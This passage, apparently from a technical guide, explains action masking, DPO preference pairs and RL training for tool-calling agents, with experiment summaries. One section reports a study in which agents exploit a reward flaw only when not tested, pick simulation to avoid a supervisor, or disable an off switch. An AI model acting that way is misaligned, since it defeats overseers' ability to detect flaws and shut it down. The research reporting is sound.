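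With masked scoring, both the policy and the reference give the worse output a probability of zero, so the loss includes the logarithm of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Setting illegal logits to minus infinity therefore produces an error value. If the program uses −100,000,000 instead, the two log-probabilities are so large in magnitude that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to multiples of 8, and their difference is meaningless. If the mask covers the policy but not the reference, it has already ruled out the worse output, so the margin is infinite, the loss is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

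Preference pairs in which both actions are legal teach the agent which legal action to choose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from an agent that fills in web forms. On the same page and with the same goal, setting a ticket's priority to "High" passes an automatic check and setting it to "Low" fails. Both values are legal, so a syntax mask could not rule out the wrong one, and the pair works with either kind of scoring.

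The mask's coverage determines whether a preference pair trains the model on format or on choice. In one published pair, the better call requests a Bitcoin price in `usd` and the worse call requests it in `USD`. The tool's schema describes the currency only as a string with a default of `usd`, so a mask built from it would allow both. If the schema had listed the permitted values, the capitalised version would have been illegal and the pair would have been unusable under masked scoring.

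Trainers disagree about whether to keep preference pairs whose outputs differ only in format. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes the expert's action at each step as the better output and one of the model's own candidates as the worse one. It discards candidates that a program can't parse, and those that differ from the expert's call only in formatting or argument order, so that the model learns which action to choose. From the rest, it picks the action, other than the expert's, that the model is most likely to take.

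*When2Call* (2025) deliberately includes damaged calls. Half of its pairs teach the model when to call a tool, answer directly, ask a question or admit that it can't help. In the other half, both outputs are tool calls, and the worse one lacks a required argument, contains a wrong value or omits one of several calls. These pairs are there to keep the model from getting worse at calling tools. Only the missing argument is always a syntax error. (The training used RPO, a relative of DPO, and a low KL weight of 0.05 worked best.)

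Agentic-DPO's approach suits an agent with a permanent syntax mask, since format pairs would teach the model what the mask already guarantees. If the agent may have to work without the mask, some format pairs with unmasked scores are useful because they raise the probability mass on legal actions, countering the kind of fall shown in the table above. A trainer who is unsure can keep the two kinds of pairs in separate files and check the effect of each.

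### Experiments with whole rollouts

Song and colleagues gave an influential early demonstration of preference training for language-model agents. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on expert rollouts.
2. Let it attempt each training task once.
3. Pair its rollout with the expert's if their rewards differ, with the higher-scoring one as the better output.
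4. Train on the pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2 with the new model.

The loss included the tokens of the agent's reasoning and actions, but not the task description or the environment's responses. The paper computes token probabilities without a legality mask. The table shows the average reward, scaled to 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model by current standards. "Unseen" means task variations absent from training.

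| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rollouts only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO performed best on every benchmark, with the largest gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Repeating the training loop improved performance for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld but for only one on ALFWorld, after which performance declined. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since every round used the same expert rollouts and training tasks.

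They also tried pairs of single actions. The agent followed the expert's rollout up to some step and then chose its own action, and the final reward determined which action was better. With the same settings as before, the WebShop score fell from 63.1 to 8.3, below the original untrained model's 17.9. A learning rate ten times lower and a β five times higher brought it back to 62.8, still no better than imitation.

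Song and colleagues suspect that the final reward was too noisy a label for a single action. Another possible explanation is a fall in legal mass. A score of 8.3 seems more likely to come from an agent that can no longer act properly than from one that makes poor choices, and both changes that restored the score keep the policy closer to the reference. Average rewards can't distinguish between the two explanations, since an illegal action and a bad purchase both lower them.

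The paper acknowledges that pairing whole rollouts treats the failed one as wrong from its first action, even if the agent made its first mistake halfway through. DPO then lowers the probability of the good calls along with the bad ones.

### Experiments with pairs from the same state

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, made single-decision pairs work by restoring the environment to exactly the same state for each alternative. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 30,395 verified rollouts. The fine-tuned model attempted a task, always taking its most likely output, while the program saved the state before up to ten of its decisions. At each saved state, the program sampled two alternative decisions, and the model continued from each, again taking its most likely outputs. A program checked whether each attempt completed the task.

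Each pair consists of one decision that led to success and one that led to failure. The DPO loss includes only the tokens of these two decisions, about 70 per decision. The rest of each attempt only determines the label. This method produced 1,150 pairs.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn (function calling) | 60.6 | 62.8 |
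| MCP-Atlas (varied tools) | 52.8 | 56.2 |

These are good results for so few pairs, but the test sets are small. The gain on MCP-Atlas is three tasks out of 89. The gain on τ²-bench comes entirely from the retail domain, where it is seven tasks out of 114. On the function-calling benchmark, scores rose by 8 points when the user left out a needed argument and fell by 1.5 points when the needed function was missing.

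The two experiments differ in almost everything besides restoring the state, including the model, the tasks and the quality of the labels, so comparing them doesn't show that restoring the state fixed the problem that Song and colleagues ran into. Both took their labels from final outcomes, but Yuan and colleagues kept only pairs of one verified success and one failure, which should make their labels less noisy. A binary label still doesn't record whether the losing decision was illegal or legal but unwise, so the gains don't show how much the model learned about each.

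DPO on pairs from the same state also does nothing to preserve two legal decisions that both succeed, because they don't form a preference pair. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by training the model towards a target distribution over all successful branches from a state.

### Millions of tool-call pairs

Restoring states requires an environment that can be reset, but Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, needed only existing conversations with tool calls. They used the call from a successful conversation as the better output and had six small models respond at the same point. Any response that differed measurably from the original call was used as a worse output. After filtering, 4.5 million of 9.65 million candidate pairs remained.

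Some of these pairs differ in format and others in the choice of call. The smallest model wrote no tool call in up to 75 percent of its failures, while the larger ones more often got the arguments wrong. In one pair, a weather service has reported that it doesn't recognise "Lisbon". The better call tries "Lisboa" and the worse one repeats "Lisbon", so the model can learn to use an error message. The Bitcoin pair above also comes from this dataset. The filter checks whether an output differs from the original call, not whether it fails, so some of the "worse" outputs may be good alternatives.

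Pötzsch and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-3B on four separate samples of up to 50,000 pairs, giving equal weight to the DPO loss and a supervised loss on the better output. For comparison, they trained the model the same way on pairs from ToolRM, an earlier dataset. The table gives scores on the function-calling benchmark, averaged over the four samples.

| | Before training | ToolRM pairs | TOUMAII pairs |
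|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.8 | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| "Live" function calls | 76.5 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 23.0 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 76.0 | 77.0 | 67.5 |

Training on TOUMAII made the model slightly better at live function calls and slightly worse overall. The biggest change was in recognising requests that no tool could handle, where its score fell by more than 8 points. Pötzsch and colleagues point out that the dataset contains no such requests. The better output is always a call, and the worse one is often a reply without a call, so the model learns to favour calls.

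A legality mask wouldn't prevent unnecessary tool calls, because they are still legal. The trainer has to add preference pairs in which declining to call a tool is the preferred output. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses such pairs. Its preferred outputs include admitting that a required tool is missing, and its rejected outputs include both invented calls and needless refusals. If the mask allows only the tools that exist, an invented call is illegal, so its pair is undefined under masked scoring. A needless refusal is legal as long as the grammar has an option to decline.

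*RaTA-Tool* (2026) avoids illegal tool names without a mask. Its model describes the tool needed for a request, and a search program picks the existing tool with the most similar description. Each preference pair compares two of the model's own descriptions by how highly the search ranks the correct tool, and the trainer discards a request if all its descriptions rank equally. Preference training can then focus on choosing the right tool, but the method does not cover the tool's arguments.

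## Running the agent without the mask

A shop might train its support agent with a mask built from its own order records, then deploy the agent with a partner's system that accepts or rejects refunds without listing which orders qualify. The agent then has to judge which refunds are legal, and masked training may have given it no incentive to learn how.

### What masked training leaves out

When the update uses masked probabilities, an illegal action's logit gets no gradient in the states where the action is illegal, so training doesn't correct the network if it gives the action a high logit there. Training also doesn't push the network to represent the difference between a state where the action is legal and a similar one where it isn't, because the mask removes the illegal action afterwards.

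In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues found that early in training, the masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was illegal. The network's features in those states were also highly correlated with its features in states where the agent could descend.

*Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) reports a more extreme case. With a hard mask, the agent's reward rose quickly, but training broke down after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on one illegal move, so the mask left no move to sample. The resulting agent played worse than one that chose moves at random.

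Agents trained with a mask can keep part of their return when it is removed, as they did in Huang and Ontañón's μRTS experiments. But the legality rate during training can't show whether a particular agent will. A working hard mask makes every action legal whatever the network's weights are, even if they are random, so the rate tests the masking program and not the model's own tendencies.

### Predicting legality from the agent's own features

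Zabounidis and colleagues propose feasibility classification, which trains the network to predict the mask. For each action, a small extra output uses the same features as the policy to estimate the probability that the action is legal. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's actions and also provides the labels for the classifier. The classifier's errors change the shared features, so the network has to learn what distinguishes a ladder from a corridor. At deployment, the program masks every action whose predicted probability of being legal is 0.5 or lower.

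Some classification errors matter much more than others. Wrongly blocking an action that the agent would almost never take does little harm, while wrongly blocking "descend" on a ladder can end the agent's progress. The training loss therefore weights each action by

w(a) = π(a | s) × | log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s) |

Here π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_pred the policy under the predicted one. The weight is large when the agent is likely to take the action and the two masks disagree about it. (To keep the logarithms finite, the calculation uses −20 instead of minus infinity for illegal actions.)

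The researchers tested this on Craftax, the smaller Craftax-Classic (17 actions), and a MiniHack corridor (11 actions). The table gives the average return for their largest network design.

| Training | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, predicted mask | Classic, true mask | Classic, predicted mask | MiniHack, true mask | MiniHack, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 | 18.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
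| Mask and classifier, unweighted | 45.0 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask and classifier, weighted | 48.8 | 43.2 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The weighting doubled the Craftax score under predicted masks. It also reduced the feature correlation from about 0.8 to 0.4, although the correlation for "descend" was still 0.65 to 0.7 early in training.

Replacing true masks with predicted ones lowered the agent's score from 48.8 to 43.2, or about 11 percent. The paper reports a drop of 2 percent, but it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without a mask.

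The mask-only agent had no trained classifier, so its "predicted mask" was meaningless. Its score of −0.9 therefore measures how it plays under a bad mask, which may be worse than having no mask.

The classifier was about 99 percent accurate, but one that rejected every action would be right more than 80 percent of the time, because few of Craftax's 43 actions are legal in a typical state. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the classifier would make at least one mistake in about a third of states if its errors were independent.

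Masked training didn't make the classifier any better. An agent trained with the classifier but no mask performed about as well under predicted masks as the agents trained with masks, and its return during training caught up with theirs within the first 400 million of the billion frames.

A language-model agent rarely needs a classifier to check syntax, because a parser can run wherever the agent does. A classifier could help with rules that depend on hidden records, such as whether the partner's system will accept a refund, but only if the conversation contains clues to the answer. The game experiments had exact labels and symbolic descriptions of the state, which make a classifier easier to train.

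### Removing the mask during training

A trainer can also let the agent practise without the mask before deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) considers this for shields, which are masks that use a model of the environment to block actions whose estimated risk is too high. It warns that if the shield disappears suddenly, the agent will have come to rely on it too heavily. It instead applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent sometimes takes a disallowed action and receives the negative reward. The CAMEL robot experiments faded their masks in a similar way.

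Fading the mask too early can again suppress actions that are rarely legal, so the trainer should wait until the agent has used those actions successfully.

Another option is to leave a fixed share of rollouts unmasked throughout training. Suppose six of eight rollouts for a prompt use the mask and earn 1, while the other two make illegal calls and earn 0. With a shared baseline of 0.75, the unmasked rollouts have an advantage of −0.75, and the update makes their illegal calls less likely. With separate baselines for masked and unmasked rollouts, every advantage would be zero. The update must also score each rollout with the probabilities it was sampled from, masked or unmasked.

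A late penalty keeps the mask on but penalises the illegal actions the agent would have taken. The evidence on penalising blocked actions is discouraging. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to play a snake game, in some cases with a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked. At regular intervals, the researchers ran 1,000 games without the shield. Agents trained without a shield learned to avoid safety violations better than any of the shielded agents, including those that received the penalty.

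The paper suggests that the shield penalized moves that could lead to a crash later, instead of the moves that caused one. Legality is simpler to check, since a program can usually detect an illegal call as soon as the agent makes it. The experiment also didn't test a penalty added only late in training.

For a legality mask, the trainer can penalise low legal mass directly:

L = L_policy − λ log Z

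Z is the legal mass and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty always pushes legal mass up, whereas unmasked scoring raises or lowers it depending on the advantage. The penalty doesn't require the agent to take any illegal actions, so it suits environments where those actions would do damage.

With the penalty, unlike with fading or mixing, the agent never makes an illegal call during training, so it never sees an error message and can't practise recovering from one. Mixing seems the better default when illegal calls are harmless, because it also shows throughout training how the agent performs without the mask. None of these experiments compares the three methods directly.

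### Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions

How an agent responds to a mask also depends on its learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose chosen actions may differ from the ones carried out. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard description of an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Their first example is a mask, for which P_A is the masked policy.

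They analyse four algorithms. Three of them learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s, by moving it towards

reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

These three differ only in the "next action" they use in this formula. The fourth, evolution strategies, tests whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Next action in the estimate | Response to the modification |
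|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | A sample from the unmodified policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually happens | Plans for it in later states but ignores it in the current one |
| Evolution strategies | None | Adapts fully |

Langlois and Everitt demonstrate the differences with a supervised task. The agent chooses whether to do the task for real or in simulation, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. Doing the task properly earns 2 for real and 0 in simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 for real and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

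Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation. The supervisor kept stopping them, and their average reward was −2.6. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and averaged 0.6. Evolution strategies behaved properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task, averaging 2.7, compared with 1.8 for behaving properly in both. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low scores, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

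Ignoring modifications isn't always safer. In another test, the agent could disable its off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later actions mostly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms did the reverse.

Trainers usually want the algorithm to adapt to a legality mask. Suppose the mask blocks refunds until the agent has authenticated the customer. An algorithm that adapts can learn to authenticate first, while one that ignores the mask plans as if the refund were already available. But adapting only means choosing well with the mask on, so an agent that has learned to authenticate first may still attempt the refund too early without the mask.

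The proof that Q-learning ignores modifications also requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent mask breaks this condition, because the agent never takes a blocked action and its value stays at the starting estimate. If that estimate is 0 and all the legal actions have negative values, the blocked action has the highest estimate and distorts the values of earlier states. Restricting the maximum to legal actions fixes this, but the algorithm then no longer ignores the mask.

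None of the four is a policy-gradient method like PPO or GRPO, but Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in one extra test. It behaved differently from the other four, and the researchers left the explanation to later work.

### When a mask counts as a modification

Whether a legality mask modifies the agent's actions depends on what the learning algorithm treats as the action:

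- With masked scoring, the mask is part of the policy, so the action that happens is the one the policy chose. The update follows the reward of the masked agent and therefore adapts to the mask.
- If a separate program filters the actions and the algorithm scores only the unmasked policy, the mask is a modification.
- If the agent submits an illegal call and the algorithm records both that call and the resulting error, the rejection is part of the environment. Even Q-learning can then learn to avoid the call.

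Langlois and Everitt point out that the last approach works only when the change depends on what the policy would do in the current state. This is true of legality masks but not of a supervisor who tests the policy in a separate simulation.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that in these models the agent's decision can depend on the state but not on how the modification turns out. For a language model, this applies to each token separately. The model's choice of a token can't depend on which token will result from the mask, but its choice of the next token can, because the resulting token is then part of its input. The text doesn't show that the mask forced the token, so the model continues as if it had chosen the token freely.

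### Testing with the mask on and off

Four measurements, before and after training, show how much an agent depends on its mask.

#### Log the legal mass

With the mask on, the sampler saves the legal mass at every masked position and multiplies these values within each call. The average product is the probability that the model would write a legal call without the mask from the same starting points. This works because masking divides each legal call's probability by its product, so weighting the call by that product restores its original probability. In the earlier binary example, half the masked strings have a product of 1/16 and half have a product of 1. The average is 17/32, which equals the unmasked probability of a legal string.

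The average covers only the situations the agent reaches with the mask on. Without the mask, early mistakes may lead it somewhere less familiar.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) reports both masked and unmasked scores for six language models on ALFWorld. The mask changed the average log-probability of an action by between −0.01 and +0.03 nats. A change of 0.03 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.97 on legal actions without the mask, so the mask had very little effect. However, the models were scored on recorded actions, and they might make more mistakes in their own rollouts.

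#### Run the same tasks both ways

The runs with and without the mask should use the same tasks, starting states and sampling settings, in a sandbox where illegal calls can't do harm. For a single decision, the trainer can also hold the reasoning fixed. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reuses the reasoning and generates only the answer, once with constraints and once without. On one of its tasks, the constraints raised the accuracy of four small Qwen models by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points.

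The mask can also make answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), applying a schema mask to small language models raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. The share that were both valid and correct was nearly the same with and without the mask, because some of the correct answers given without it were in malformed outputs that a program couldn't use.

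Evaluations need to measure task scores and legality separately. The walking robot that Stolz and colleagues trained without a mask or a power limit earned a high reward, although only 0.05 percent of its actions would have met the limit. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training.

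#### Count the blocked attempts

The sampler can record what the mask blocks by first drawing each token from the unmasked policy. If the token is illegal, the sampler logs it and draws again from the masked policy. This gives the same output probabilities as ordinary masking. The legal mass at each step is the total probability that the unmasked policy assigns to legal tokens. The share of calls with at least one blocked attempt should be close to 1 minus the product of the legal masses in a call, averaged over calls.

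The record also shows what kind of mistake the agent makes. If most blocked attempts have missing brackets, keeping a parser at deployment solves the problem with little overhead. If most are refunds for ineligible orders, the agent needs better information or more training on that rule.

#### Change the schema

An agent may write legal calls because it follows the schema in its prompt, or because it has memorised one format. To find out which, the trainer can rename an argument from `order` to `order_id`, put the new schema in the prompt and measure legal mass again. The trainer can also change a rule, such as the largest refund the agent may give, to test whether the agent applies the new limit or the one it learned.

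When Dang and Ermon switched a function-calling benchmark from JSON to Python, the accuracy of one unconstrained diffusion model, Dream, fell from 63.9 to 22.4 percent. The accuracy of another, LLaDA, fell only from 59.6 to 50.3 percent. Dang and Ermon suggest that the models can choose the right function but often get the format wrong.

### A worked example with made-up numbers

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 200 tasks of five calls each. Suppose also that any illegal call ends the task and that errors are independent. The figures below are invented.

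| Measurement (made-up numbers) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Legal calls, mask on | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks solved, mask on | 50% | 80% |
| Average legal mass of a call | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calls with a blocked attempt | 4% | 10% |
| Tasks solved, mask off | 41% | 47% |
| Average legal mass of a call, renamed arguments | 0.94 | 0.60 |

With the mask on, the agent solves 30 percentage points more tasks after training, and every call is legal, as it was before. But its legal mass has fallen to 0.90 per call, a drop that can also happen under DPO. Without the mask, only 59 percent of five-call rollouts would avoid an illegal call (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so the agent would solve about 47 percent of the tasks. That is 6 points more than before training, which could be chance because the standard error for 200 tasks is about 5 points.

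The last row suggests that the agent now relies on the old argument names. Before training, renaming them barely affected legal mass, so the new names aren't hard in themselves. After training, the agent writes a legal call only 60 percent of the time with the new names. If the shop expects its tools to change, it could vary the names during training and include some unmasked rollouts. If it can always supply the mask and rarely changes its tools, it may reasonably accept this dependence.
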